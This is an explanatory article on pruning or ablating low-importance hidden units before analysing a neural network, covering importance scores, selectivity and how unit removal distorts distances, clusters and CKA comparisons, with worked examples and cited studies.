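# Removing Low-Importance Units Before Analysing a Neural Network: Does It Clarify or Distort the Structure?

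## What does it mean to remove units before analysing a network?

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple computing nodes. Each node multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its own weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. The result is a single number called the node's activation. Training adjusts the weights and constants until the last layer gives the desired answers. The layers between the first and the last are called hidden layers, and their nodes are called hidden units.

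A hidden layer produces a list of activations for each input. Rauber, Fadel and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, treat that list as an alternative, learned description of the input. Stacking the lists for *n* inputs as rows gives the layer's representation, a table *H* with *n* rows and *K* columns, where *K* is the number of units in the layer. The entry in row *k* and column *i* is the activation of unit *i* on input *k*, so each row describes one input and each column describes one unit by its activations on all the inputs. *Spectral structural distortion reveals redundant neurons in neural networks* (2026) also starts from this description of a unit.

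The tables are large. Rauber and colleagues recorded 2,000 test images in networks with 1,000 units per hidden layer, which makes two million numbers for each layer. What a researcher usually wants from them is latent structure: clusters, symmetries, shared factors or modules, none of which anyone can read off single numbers. Hence the need for pictures. The common ones are these:

- An activation map draws one column as an image, with one pixel per input, which is most natural when the inputs are themselves positions in an image.
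- Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the rows vary most and plots the rows along the first two or three of them.
- t-SNE places the inputs on a plane so that rows close to each other in the table stay neighbours, while long distances on the plane mean little.
- UMAP has much the same aim, and works by linking each row to its nearest neighbours and laying the resulting web out flat.
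- A dissimilarity table lists, for every pair of inputs, how far apart their rows are.

*Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2019) lists PCA, t-SNE and UMAP as tools for visualising activations.

Such pictures need careful interpretation even when no units have been removed. Rauber and colleagues made a t-SNE plot of the last hidden layer of a network for classifying handwritten digits before training, when its weights were random. The digits already formed visible groups. On average, 84 per cent of a point's six nearest neighbours belonged to its own class, compared with 89 per cent in a plot of the raw images. Training separated the classes far more sharply, but a cluster alone does not prove that the network has learned anything, because it may already be present in the inputs.

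### Omission, ablation, and pruning with retraining

"Removing" a unit can mean three quite different operations, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

In omission, the researcher runs the trained network unchanged, records *H*, and then deletes columns from the record. If *S* is the set of units kept, this leaves a narrower table *H*<sub>S</sub> with the same rows, and all its values come from the original network. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) did this with ResNet50, an image-recognition network, in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*. They trained a simple linear classifier on a random 20 per cent of the units in the network's last hidden layer. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this classifier came within 5 per cent of the accuracy of one trained on the whole layer. They could discard about 90 per cent of the units before accuracy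 on CIFAR-10 fell below nine tenths of the full-layer figure, but only about 20 per cent when the task was to sort images of flowers into 102 classes.

Analysis by omission can show what information the kept units hold and how they arrange the inputs. It cannot show whether the network uses that information, because omitting units from the analysis leaves the later layers unchanged. Nanda and colleagues trained new classifiers on the reduced table, and these may use the layer's activations differently from how the network uses them to produce its output.

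Ablation interferes with the running network by holding a unit's activation constant, so that everything downstream computes from altered values. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) use it on small language models trained with most weights at zero to make their workings easier to trace. They freeze each deleted node at its mean activation over the training data. They then check that the few remaining nodes can still do the task, and that deleting only those nodes ruins performance. Both results are evidence about what the model uses, which they could not have obtained by just leaving nodes out of the analysis.

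The difficulty is choosing the constant that replaces a unit's activation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary choice, because nothing makes it a neutral state for a component. According to *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), both zeros and means can push activations outside their normal range, so a fall in performance can reflect both the neuron's importance and the effect of abnormal values. In its tests on the language model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, ablating the top-ranked 0.1 per cent of neurons lowered accuracy in one domain of tasks by 6.2 points with means and 8.5 with zeros. In another domain, accuracy fell by 8.0 points with means and 6.2 with zeros.

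Removing units can also change what the remaining units do. The LessWrong post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* repeated the work of Gao and colleagues, mostly setting removed nodes to zero instead of their mean activation. It found nodes that played one role in the original model and a different one once their neighbours were gone. The same procedure even found about 30 nodes that could do a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, with more than 95 per cent accuracy. An ablated network therefore performs a new computation, and its abilities are only indirect evidence of what the original does.

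In an ordinary feedforward network, the difference between ablation and omission matters less for the layer where units are removed. Units in the same layer do not feed into each other, so the remaining columns keep their values, and a column held constant adds nothing to the variance or to the straight-line distance between rows. A PCA plot of that layer is therefore the same with either method, but the results differ from the next layer on.

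Prune-and-retrain changes the network most. *Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning* (2020) describes the routine as training the network to completion, pruning it, and training it again to recover the lost accuracy. Retraining alters the surviving weights, so a table recorded afterwards describes a different network. The table can show that a smaller network is enough for the task and how that network organises the inputs, but it is weak evidence about the original. Zhang (2026) shows one reason why in *Sparse but Not Simpler*. Zhang pruned individual weights, not whole units, from a vision transformer (a type of image classifier) and compared it with an unpruned copy given the same extra training. On several measures of how selectively single units and learned features respond, the extra training alone made about as much difference as the pruning. Someone comparing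 only the networks before and after pruning would have attributed all of the change to pruning.

Only omission leaves the network under study unchanged. It is therefore the safest basis for claims about how a particular trained network arranges what it has learned. Such claims need further argument when they are based on an ablated or retrained network.

### From skeletons to compression

The idea of cutting a network down to understand it is almost as old as modern training methods. In 1988 Mozer and Smolensky complained in *Skeletonization* that anyone who looks inside a network sees only "a big pile of goo". They proposed scoring each unit, roughly by how much the error would grow without it, removing the lowest scorer, retraining the network until it is back up to standard, and repeating, a procedure now called prune-and-retrain. They hoped for faster learning, better generalisation,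 and networks that a person could describe in a few rules. They remarked that for this last purpose one may prefer a simple network that is right in 95 per cent of cases to a complex one that is always right.

The examples are small enough to check easily. In one, a network had to tell eastbound from westbound toy trains using seven features, most of them partly correlated with the answer. Either of two pairs of features, out of 21 possible pairs, is enough for the task. The procedure, applied here to the input units, left one of these two pairs in all 100 runs, whereas random removal would do so 9.5 per cent of the time.

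Another example shows what removing a unit can hide. The network has four on–off inputs, A to D, and its output should be on when A and B are both on (the rule) or when all four inputs are off (the exception). When trained with two hidden units, the network uses one for the rule and the other for the exception. The exception unit gets a much lower score because it accounts for only one of the sixteen possible cases. Removing it leaves a smaller network that is easy to describe and correct in the other fifteen. Mozer and Smolensky presented this as a success in finding the rule, but a reader who saw only the smaller network would not learn that the original also handled an exception.

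They were also somewhat surprised that they could often remove a hidden unit without retraining and stay above the performance criterion. They inferred that their networks did not spread the solution over all the hidden units. In *The Incredible Shrinking Neural Network*, Sharma, Wolfe and Raj (2017) regard this as the earlier paper's most important result and complain that the field forgot it. They say later work aimed at generalisation and memory savings, and mostly removed single weights. Recent definitions support their account. *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks* (2025) introduces pruning as a compression technique, followed by fine-tuning to make up for the loss.

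Sharma and colleagues returned to removing whole units. They ranked the 100 hidden units of a small digit-recognition network once, then removed them from the bottom of the list without retraining. Performance began to fall immediately, even when they based the ranking on switching off each unit and measuring the effect. The low-ranked units still mattered because removing one changed how much the others mattered. With a procedure that accounted for this but required more computation, they report removing 40 to 70 per cent of the units with little effect. The 1988 inference therefore holds in a weaker form. Many units are dispensable, but a single ranking does not identify which of them can be removed together.

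Some researchers, such as Gao and colleagues, have since returned to the goal of understanding networks. Zhang writes that sparse networks are commonly expected to be easier to interpret, and tested this expectation because it might not hold.

### Two expectations

One possible reason that removing units makes a network's structure clearer is that most of the units are clutter. A network with far more units than its task requires may contain many near-copies of the same few units, plus some that do little. These extra units obscure a structure that a few well-chosen units would show clearly.

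In *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations*, Mele, Castagna and colleagues (2026) built a case in which this is true by design. They took a "teacher" network with two hidden units and a "student" with ten, and set the student's weights so that each teacher unit had five exact copies. They then searched for the subset of student units that best preserved the distinctions the full layer makes between inputs, using only the signs of the activations and no knowledge of the teacher. Two units were enough, one copy of each teacher unit. With a teacher of five units and a student of 25, five were enough. In both cases, the selected units show the teacher's organisation without the duplicates.

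When students learned from the teacher's examples instead, their units became close but not exact copies. These slight differences were enough to increase the smallest selection that represented all the teacher's units equally from two units to four in the small case, and from five to 15 in the large one, which is more than half of the layer.

The opposite expectation is that a layer spreads its information over many units, so a selected few misrepresent it. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a network trained to report two features of its input, one easy (a linear function) and one hard (a highly nonlinear one). The network reported both perfectly on new inputs, but the easy feature accounted for over 50 per cent of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one for about 5 per cent. Most units responded to the easy feature, and even those that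 carried the hard one tended to respond more strongly to the easy one. Lampinen and colleagues warn that researchers may drop such mixed units from an analysis, or group them with units that carry only the easy feature. Selecting units by their variance or by how cleanly they respond would then tend to remove the hard feature from the analysis, although reporting it is one of the network's two tasks.

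A second experiment by Mele and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained a layer of 30 units to tell two kinds of signal apart. It developed 15 "localised" units, each with its weights concentrated on one stretch of the input, and 15 "oscillatory" units, whose weights alternate in sign across the input. Either group alone could separate the two kinds of signal. Late in training, the best selections of about ten units or more were almost entirely oscillatory, while very small ones were almost entirely localised. A researcher who kept either 15 units or four would therefore see an orderly layer of a single type and not suspect that the network has both.

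The disagreement is about whether the kept units contain the same information as the discarded ones. They do if the discarded units are exact copies of them, but may not if units are mixed or the network has parallel solutions. Nanda and colleagues' results suggest that the answer also depends on the task, since a fifth of a layer was plenty for ten classes but far too little for 102.

### What counts as clarifying or distorting

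A researcher might find structure in the reduced table *H*<sub>S</sub>, such as ten clusters of inputs. Removing units clarifies this structure if it is also in the full network and reappears on held-out inputs, which were not used to score or select the units. Removing units distorts the full network's structure if it adds to that structure or loses part of it.

Whether removing units clarifies or distorts depends on the structure in question. In the example of the rule and its exception, the skeleton clarifies the rule but distorts by losing the exception. A structure can also be present in the full network without being visible in a picture of it. In the network that Lampinen and colleagues describe, the first principal components of the complete layer show clear clusters for the easy feature and hardly any order for the hard one, although the output for both is computed from that same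 layer by a linear rule. If leaving out some units made the hard feature visible, the picture would be showing something real, but a researcher would have to establish this by measuring the feature in the complete table *H*, for instance with a linear classifier, rather than just comparing two plots by eye.

Researchers nevertheless often compare networks by eye. *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks* (2025) presents t-SNE plots of a layer of 24 units, trained to tell handwritten fours from nines, before and after the removal of 95 per cent of the network's weights. The two plots look alike, with one compact cluster per digit, and the paper concludes that the rich geometry of the original has survived. The plots support the survival of the two clusters, but they are poor evidence that any finer structure survived, such as the arrangement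 of different styles of nine within their cluster.

Testing on held-out inputs guards against finding structure that belongs to the sample and not to the network. The test is stricter if some of those inputs are of an unfamiliar kind. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small language models on sequences of nested brackets. They then simplified the internal vectors that determine which earlier bracket the model attends to, keeping only their main directions of variation. With four dimensions, the simplified version gave almost the same predictions as the original on new sequences with familiar patterns of nesting. On unfamiliar patterns, the original still did almost perfectly, but the simplified version's predictions differed considerably from it. Although this study kept directions rather than units,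 removing units can produce the same problem, so a researcher who wants to say how the network works in general has to test the reduced version on both kinds of input.

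## How is a unit's importance scored, and what does a low score mean?

An importance score is a number given to each unit so that researchers can rank the units in a layer and remove the lowest-ranked ones. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues, 2016) compares many of the common scores on image classifiers. In the formulas below, *h*<sub>ki</sub> is the activation of unit *i* on input *k*, *n* is the number of inputs, and *E* is the network's average error over those inputs.

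- Size of weights: the mean of *w*² over the unit's incoming weights *w*. This needs no data at all.
- Variance of activation: (1/*n*) Σ<sub>k</sub> (*h*<sub>ki</sub> − *m*<sub>i</sub>)², where *m*<sub>i</sub> is the unit's mean activation.
- Silence: the share of inputs on which *h*<sub>ki</sub> = 0. It suits units with the common ReLU function, which turns every negative sum into zero. A large share counts as low importance.
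- Ablation: |*E*(unit *i* held at zero) − *E*|, the change in error when the unit is switched off in the running network.
- Gradient estimate: (1/*n*) Σ<sub>k</sub> |*h*<sub>ki</sub> × *g*<sub>ki</sub>|, where the gradient *g*<sub>ki</sub> is the rate at which the error on input *k* changes with the unit's activation.
- Shapley value: the average of *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) over all orders in which the units could be switched on one by one. Here *S* is the set of units already on when *i* joins, and *v*(*S*) is the network's performance with only those units working. The idea comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players.
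- Similarity: the distance from the unit's column to the nearest other column, after subtracting each column's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The squared distance between two such columns is 2*n*(1 − *r*), where *r* is their correlation, so a distance of zero means that the two units rise and fall together perfectly.

### What the cheap scores measure

Weight size and variance both depend on a scale that is partly arbitrary. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and constant by ten, and dividing its outgoing weights by ten, leaves the network's output unchanged for every input. The ablation score stays the same, and so does the gradient estimate, because the activation grows tenfold while the gradient shrinks tenfold. But the weight score and the variance both rise a hundredfold. A low variance shows that a column adds little to the distances between the rows of *H*, but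 the network may still depend on the unit.

High variance doesn't guarantee importance either. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) point out in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* that a unit may track an input feature that varies a lot but is irrelevant to the answer.

Weights may be more informative when judged by how far training has moved them. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a small network on handwritten digits, with 20 units in its first hidden layer. They compared each unit's incoming weights with the random distribution used to initialise them. Four units had weights that still looked random, and ablating these units did little damage. Across 20 more networks, removing the units whose weights had moved furthest from the starting distribution tended to do the most damage.

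The silence score is most reliable for units that never fire. In one of Amjad and colleagues' networks, only about 70 of the 250 units in a hidden layer were active, and ablating the rest had a negligible effect. The score is much less reliable for units that fire rarely. A perfect detector for the digit six is silent on roughly nine out of ten digits. The exception unit in Mozer and Smolensky's example would be silent in 15 out of 16 cases, yet it was the only unit that handled the exception.

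Ablation measures the effect on the output directly, but it takes a separate run through the data for every unit. The gradient estimate gets all the scores from the calculation already used in training. If the error changes at rate *g* with respect to the activation, and the activation drops from *h* to zero, the error should change by about −*g* × *h*. This is exact only if the error changes linearly with the activation. The formula takes the absolute value for each input before averaging because, as Molchanov and colleagues explain, the positive and negative values of *g* × *h* largely cancel once training has converged. Their plain average is therefore close to zero even for a unit that affects the output for many inputs.

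### Two units that do the same job

Suppose that units A and B both fire for the digit six, and that the later layers recognise a six if either of them fires. Ablating only A or only B leaves the network able to recognise every six, so each unit scores zero. A researcher who removes every unit with a score of zero removes both, and the network can no longer recognise a six. Each score is correct for removing one unit from an otherwise complete network, but adding the two scores does not give the effect of removing both units.

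The gradient estimate has the same weakness. If one of the two units is already enough to make the output level off, a small change to either doesn't affect the output, so both gradients are zero.

Shapley values do give both units in the pair credit. If A is switched on first, it raises *v* from 0 to 1 and B then adds nothing; if B comes first, the contributions are reversed. Averaged over the two orders, each unit scores one half, and the two scores add up to the full value of the pair. A layer of only 20 units has more than a million subsets, so in practice researchers have to sample some of the orders. A cut-off is also still risky. With ten copies instead of two, each copy scores one tenth, and a researcher who discards everything below 0.2 loses the whole group.

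Amjad and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which the class is "yes" if exactly one of two on–off units is on. Either unit's state alone gives no information about the class, so a score based on what each unit carries by itself is zero for both. Ablation ranks both units highest because the network fails without either. With *v* now defined as performance above chance, the scores compare as follows.

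| Score of each unit | Either unit is enough | Both units are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the class in that unit alone | full | none |
| Ablation | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ |

The Shapley value is the same in both columns, although a researcher can safely drop one unit in the first case and neither in the second. Ablating one unit at a time distinguishes the two cases, but in the first case A and B both score zero, as they would if they did nothing. A researcher has to remove both units together to distinguish a redundant pair from a useless one.

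Meyes and colleagues removed pairs of units from their digit network, which classified 94.6 per cent of test images correctly. Units 12 and 19 both helped it recognise the digit six. With both gone, the network misclassified more than half of the sixes that it had still got right after losing either one alone. Unlike with A and B, however, removing either unit by itself also did harm. Removing unit 12 lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 percentage points and accuracy on sixes by about 30 points. Removing unit 19 lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points, mostly through errors on the digit one. The two units were therefore only partly redundant, since they backed each other up for many sixes but also did other work that they did not share.

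Larger layers can have far more spare capacity. In a layer of 500 units, Amjad and colleagues found that 100 well-chosen units were enough for full performance, yet they had to ablate about 250 of the highest-ranked units before the network could no longer classify. Ablating any single unit in such a layer is likely to have almost no measurable effect.

In language models, a low ablation score can also result from self-repair, in which a later component responds to the altered values and supplies some of what the ablated component provided. Suppose an early component adds 3 to the model's preference for the right next word, and a later one adds 1 normally but 3 when the early one is off. Ablating the early component lowers the total from 4 to 3, so it gets a score of 1, although it supplied 3 in the intact model. A similarity score might not reveal this connection, because the later component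 behaves differently while the early one is working.

### How far the scores agree

Molchanov and colleagues treated ablation as the standard and checked how well scores that take less compute match its ranking. They used two image classifiers, AlexNet and VGG-16, on pictures of flowers, pictures of birds, and ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The table gives the rank correlation within layers, where 1 means the same order as ablation and 0 means no relation.

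| Network and images | Weight size | Spread of activation | Share of inputs with activity | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, flowers | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| AlexNet, birds | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.57 | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.58 |
| VGG-16, flowers | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| VGG-16, birds | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.73 |

The gradient estimate ranks first in every row, but the order of the other scores changes with the dataset. For AlexNet, weight size is the worst score on the flowers dataset but almost ties for the best on ImageNet, where the two activity-based scores are nearly useless. Good results from one of these scores on one dataset are therefore little reason to trust it on another.

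Importance scores are also harder to compare between layers than within one. When Molchanov and colleagues ranked units from all layers of a VGG-16 network trained to classify birds, the correlation between the raw gradient estimate and the measured effect of ablation fell to 0.14. Rescaling the scores within each layer raised it to 0.73.

In *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019) reported that the measured effect of removing units from networks trained on ImageNet had a correlation above 0.93 with an improved gradient estimate, which uses squares instead of absolute values. Sharma and colleagues (2017) had been much more pessimistic about such estimates. They trained a network with 100 hidden units to compute the cosine function and removed units one at a time, re-ranking the rest after each removal. When they ranked units by the measured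 effect of switching each one off, the error hardly rose until 90 per cent of the units had gone. A straight-line gradient estimate made decent choices for about 40 removals, and a version that also used the curvature of the error did so for a little over 50.

These findings are compatible. The figure of 0.93 concerns the ranking of units in a given network, whereas Sharma and colleagues tested long series of removals without retraining, where one bad early choice affects every later step. Their networks were also tiny, so each unit probably mattered more and a linear approximation was less accurate at predicting the effect of switching it off. Molchanov and colleagues also saw the contributions of units change during pruning, and they usually removed only about 2 per cent of the original units before scoring again.

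One of Sharma and colleagues' smaller networks shows why the scores shift. As they removed units using the curvature-based estimate, the error rose sharply, then fell back to almost zero after the sixth removal. They concluded that the removed units had been cancelling one another's influence. Unlike A and B, the units in such a group can each score high even though the group as a whole contributes nothing, because removing only some of them leaves the influence of the rest uncancelled.

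More recent work tries to score a unit by how its behaviour relates to that of other units. *Spectral structural distortion reveals redundant neurons in neural networks* links each unit to the units that behave most like it, once using the sums that enter the layer's activation function and once using the activations that come out. It then looks for the patterns across units in which the two sets of links differ most. A unit scores high if its links are strongly stretched in those patterns, and low if the function mostly preserves them.

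The study tested the score by ablating small groups of units in LeNet-5, an early image classifier, trained on handwritten digits. Ablating high-score groups reduced accuracy by an average of 0.719 percentage points more than ablating low-score groups. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small, and the test did not include a rival score or random removal for comparison. The result supports the claim that the score is related to ablation damage, but it is still unknown whether the score identifies dispensable units better than the gradient estimate does.

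### Selective units are not always important ones

Researchers are drawn to units that respond to one recognisable thing. The usual measure of this is class selectivity, (*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is the unit's mean activation for the class that activates it most and *b* is its mean activation for all other classes. It is 1 for a unit that responds to only one class and 0 for a unit that responds equally to all classes. Keeping the selective units would leave a structure that is easy to label.

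Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether removing the most selective units also does the most damage to the network. In a network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a network for the small photographs of CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and there was none in the later layers. They inferred that methods that explain a network through its most selective units may be misleading.

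Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy is too coarse a measure. They studied a version of AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Ablating a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. The average hides such losses because a 23-point drop in one of 365 classes lowers it by only about 0.06 points.

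Zhou and colleagues then measured each unit's importance by its largest accuracy loss in any single class, and by that measure the selective units did tend to matter more. The largest of 365 changes will usually be above zero by chance alone, so the size of these losses calls for some caution. But the affected classes matched what the units respond to, which chance would not produce. For instance, ablating a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points and also reduced it on fountains and hot springs.

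Amjad and colleagues found a different reason for the weak correlation. In their digit networks, units in the second hidden layer carried more information about the class than units in the first, but were also more redundant. Ranking both layers together and removing the lowest scorers therefore removes first-layer units, on which everything later depends, and makes low-scoring units look the most important. Within a single layer of ReLU units, more informative and selective units were generally more important. This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that holds within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled.

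The explanation is incomplete because Morcos and colleagues also analysed layers separately. Their image networks used batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, and Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relation in networks trained that way. Amjad and colleagues also removed many units cumulatively, whereas Morcos and colleagues related selectivity to the effect of removing single units. Removing one unit can look harmless if other units perform the same function.

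Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, objected to ablation itself because it shows what happens when a trained network loses a unit, but not whether the network needed to develop selective units. To test this, they added a term to the training objective that rewards or penalises selectivity. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, they could cut average selectivity to two fifths of its normal level without losing accuracy, and to about a twentieth with a loss of around 2 per cent. In another network, trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, lowering selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2 per cent. Raising selectivity made every network perform worse. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) suggests from these results that selectivity in single units may be a red herring.

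The success of a network trained to avoid selective units does not show that the bed unit is idle in a different network that has it. Neither kind of experiment makes selectivity a safe criterion for choosing which units to display. According to *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), selectivity is important for learning in the first epochs, or passes through the training data. A unit could therefore have helped the network learn and still score low once training is finished.

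### Low importance relative to what?

In image classifiers too, ablation scores depend on whether a unit's output is replaced with zero or with the mean. Zeros did significantly less damage than means in Morcos and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, but slightly more in a few of Amjad and colleagues' networks.

Retraining changes the conclusion far more. Meyes and colleagues also studied VGG-19, a larger image classifier, and picked the two layers in which ablation hurt most. They removed a quarter of the units in one of these layers and trained the network further. After one pass through the training data, its top-five accuracy (how often the right class is among its top five guesses) was within one percentage point of the original. After repeated rounds of removal and retraining had eliminated about 80 per cent of a layer's units, accuracy was still less than four points below the original.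 Most of the units in the layers that ablation ranked as most important were therefore dispensable once the network was retrained.

A single score for the whole task can also combine losses on some parts of it with gains on others. In the small digit network, removing unit 3 lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but improved recognition of fives by 5.7 points.

*Under the Hood of Neural Networks* reports that how strongly a unit activates, how selective it is, and what happens when it is ablated are each insufficient on their own to establish its importance for the overall task. In a network trained on pictures of clothing, the units most selective for a class were not necessarily the most active when the network was shown that class. Combining several scores can reveal such disagreements, but it cannot determine which score matters for a particular analysis.

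"Low importance" is therefore always relative to a task, a dataset and a way of removing the unit. For example, a low score might mean that holding one unit at zero, with all others in place, barely changed the average error on a given set of inputs. That is weak evidence of what happens when fifty such units are removed together, and simplifying a network for analysis usually means removing many at once. Mele and colleagues avoid this particular problem by scoring whole sets of units with a quantity called mapping entropy.

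A layer can also contain information that the network doesn't use. If a unit cleanly separates indoor from outdoor photographs but the later layers give it a weight of zero, its ablation score and gradient estimate are both exactly zero. Yet its column may account for the most visible division in a plot of *H*. Omitting the unit would then make that division fade or vanish without changing any of the network's answers.

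## What does removing units do to distances and clusters in a representation?

PCA plots, t-SNE, UMAP and dissimilarity tables all depend on how far apart the rows of *H* are. The squared straight-line distance between inputs *k* and *l* is a sum with one term per unit:

*D*<sub>kl</sub> = Σ<sub>i</sub> (*h*<sub>ki</sub> − *h*<sub>li</sub>)²

The squared Euclidean distance between two inputs' activations is a sum of squared differences, one per unit. Removing a unit drops its term from the sum, so the distance can shrink or stay the same but cannot grow. Removal can therefore make inputs with different activations indistinguishable, but it cannot separate inputs whose activations were identical in the full layer.

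Clusters can still become sharper, because they depend on relative distances. Suppose squared distances average 50 between two groups of inputs and 40 within them, and the removed units contribute 38 to each average. That leaves 12 between the groups and 2 within them. The ratio rises from 1.25 to 6, so two groups that were barely separated in the full layer now look clearly separate.

Each unit contributes about twice the variance of its activation to the average squared distance between pairs of inputs. Removing the lowest-variance units therefore reduces this average less than removing any other set of the same size. If those units hold 5 per cent of the layer's total variance, the average falls by 5 per cent, but some pairs may lose far more. In Mozer and Smolensky's example of a rule with one exception, the exceptional input differs from 11 of the other 15 only in the activation of the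 exception unit, which is almost always off. Removing that low-variance unit reduces those 11 distances to zero.

### Random and targeted omission

Suppose a researcher keeps *m* of the layer's *K* units at random and multiplies the remaining sum by *K*/*m* to make up for the missing terms. Every unit has the same chance of staying, so the rescaled sum equals *D*<sub>kl</sub> on average over all possible selections. Its variance over those selections is

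*K*²(1 − *m*/*K*)*s*²/*m*

where *s*² is the variance of the *K* terms across units, with *K* − 1 as the divisor. The factor 1 − *m*/*K* brings the variance down to zero when the researcher keeps every unit.

The size of the error depends on how evenly the distance is spread across the units. When a researcher keeps 100 units from a layer of 1,000, the typical error is 9.5 per cent of the squared distance if the standard deviation of the units' contributions to it equals their mean. If one unit contributes the whole distance, the typical error rises to three times the squared distance. Nine in ten selections then omit that unit and give zero, and the rest give ten times the true value.

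Text embeddings, the lists of numbers that search systems use to represent passages of text, seem closer to the even case. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) cites a finding by Takeshita and colleagues that randomly removing up to half of the numbers does little damage to retrieval and classification.

When a score determines which units to remove, it selects the same units every time, so the errors in distance do not average out as they do under random removal. For each pair of inputs, the rescaled squared distance is wrong by *K* times the difference between the mean term of the kept units and the mean term of all units. With a variance score, the kept terms are larger than usual, so the rescaled distances are too long on average. The error also differs from pair to pair, and is largest when the kept units include a disproportionately large or small share of the units that separate the two inputs.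 Recording more inputs makes the estimate more precise but does not correct these errors.

Adding inputs also helps only to a limited extent when units are selected at random. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, studied how well the difference between two systems, such as two networks or a network and a brain area, can be measured from a random sample of units in each. Their measure compares the two systems' tables of squared distances. They proved a bound on the variance of their estimate that depends on 1/*M* + 1/*N*<sub>1</sub> + 1/*N*<sub>2</sub>, where *M* is the number of inputs and *N*<sub>1</sub> and *N*<sub>2</sub> are the numbers of sampled units. With 50 units from each system, going from 1,000 inputs to 10,000 lowers that sum only from 0.041 to 0.0401. Tests on trained image classifiers and recordings from monkey visual cortex followed the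 same pattern, and Xiong and colleagues recommend sampling about as many units as inputs. The theorem covers only random samples, so the bound is not guaranteed for units picked by a score.

### An example with shape and colour

Suppose a network is trained to name the shape in an image, and each image shows a circle or a square that is either red or blue. One layer has eight units. Four of them are on for circles and off for squares, and the other four are on for red and off for blue. The later layers don't use the colour units.

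Two inputs that differ only in shape have a squared distance of 4, and so do two that differ only in colour. Inputs that differ in both have a squared distance of 8. The four kinds of input therefore sit at the corners of a square, with shape along one side and colour along the other.

The colour units have ablation scores of exactly zero, so a researcher who removes the four lowest-scoring units keeps only the shape units. Red and blue circles then coincide, as do red and blue squares, so all inputs fall on two points. Held-out inputs would not reveal the loss, because new images would fall on the same two points. A variance score would not have singled out the colour units, because all eight units have the same variance when there are equal numbers of each kind of input.

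There are 70 possible selections when four of the eight units are kept at random. The table shows the squared lengths of the two sides, doubled to make up for the missing half of the units.

| Units kept of each kind | Selections | Picture | Squared sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 36 | square | 4 and 4 |
| 3 and 1 | 32 | rectangle | 6 and 2 |
| 4 and 0 | 2 | two points | 8 and 0 |

The average squared side is 4, as in the full layer, and the variance formula gives a standard deviation of about 1.5. A single selection can therefore mislead, even though the selections are right on average. Only one of the 70 selections gives the collapsed picture that targeted removal always produces. One other selection also gives a collapsed picture, which shows colour without shape.

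Random selection distorts distances much less when there are more units. Suppose 400 units coded shape and 400 coded colour, and the researcher kept a random half of the 800. The typical error in a squared side would be about 3.5 per cent, so almost every selection would look like a square. Removing only the colour units would still reduce the square to two points.

Whether those two points clarify the structure depends on what the researcher wants to know. They fairly summarise the distinctions the network uses to name shapes, but they misrepresent how the layer arranges its inputs, because the layer separates red from blue as widely as it separates circles from squares. If the researcher is looking for signs that the network retains information it doesn't need to name shapes, removing the units deletes the evidence.

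The example also shows why similarity scores need careful interpretation. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a common score for comparing two representations of the same inputs. It subtracts each column's mean in each table, takes the dot products between all pairs of rows, and measures how well the two sets of dot products agree. A score of 1 means the same geometry apart from rotation and overall size. Compared with the full layer, the squares score 1, the rectangles 0.89 and the collapsed pictures 0.71. Over the 70 selections, the squared distances are right on average, but the average score is 0.94 because errors in either direction can lower the score but never raise it above 1.

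Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, found this downward bias in activations of ResNet18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 photographs, using random mixtures of units in place of random selections. With few mixtures, the weaker directions of variation blended into one another, and the CKA between the sample and the complete layer became badly misleading. Xiong and colleagues proved that no estimator of CKA is unbiased when units are a sample. Their squared distance does have an unbiased estimator, which leaves out every comparison of an input or a unit with itself. A CKA below 1 after targeted removal is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the CKA for the same number of random units.

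### Standardising, and units that are always zero

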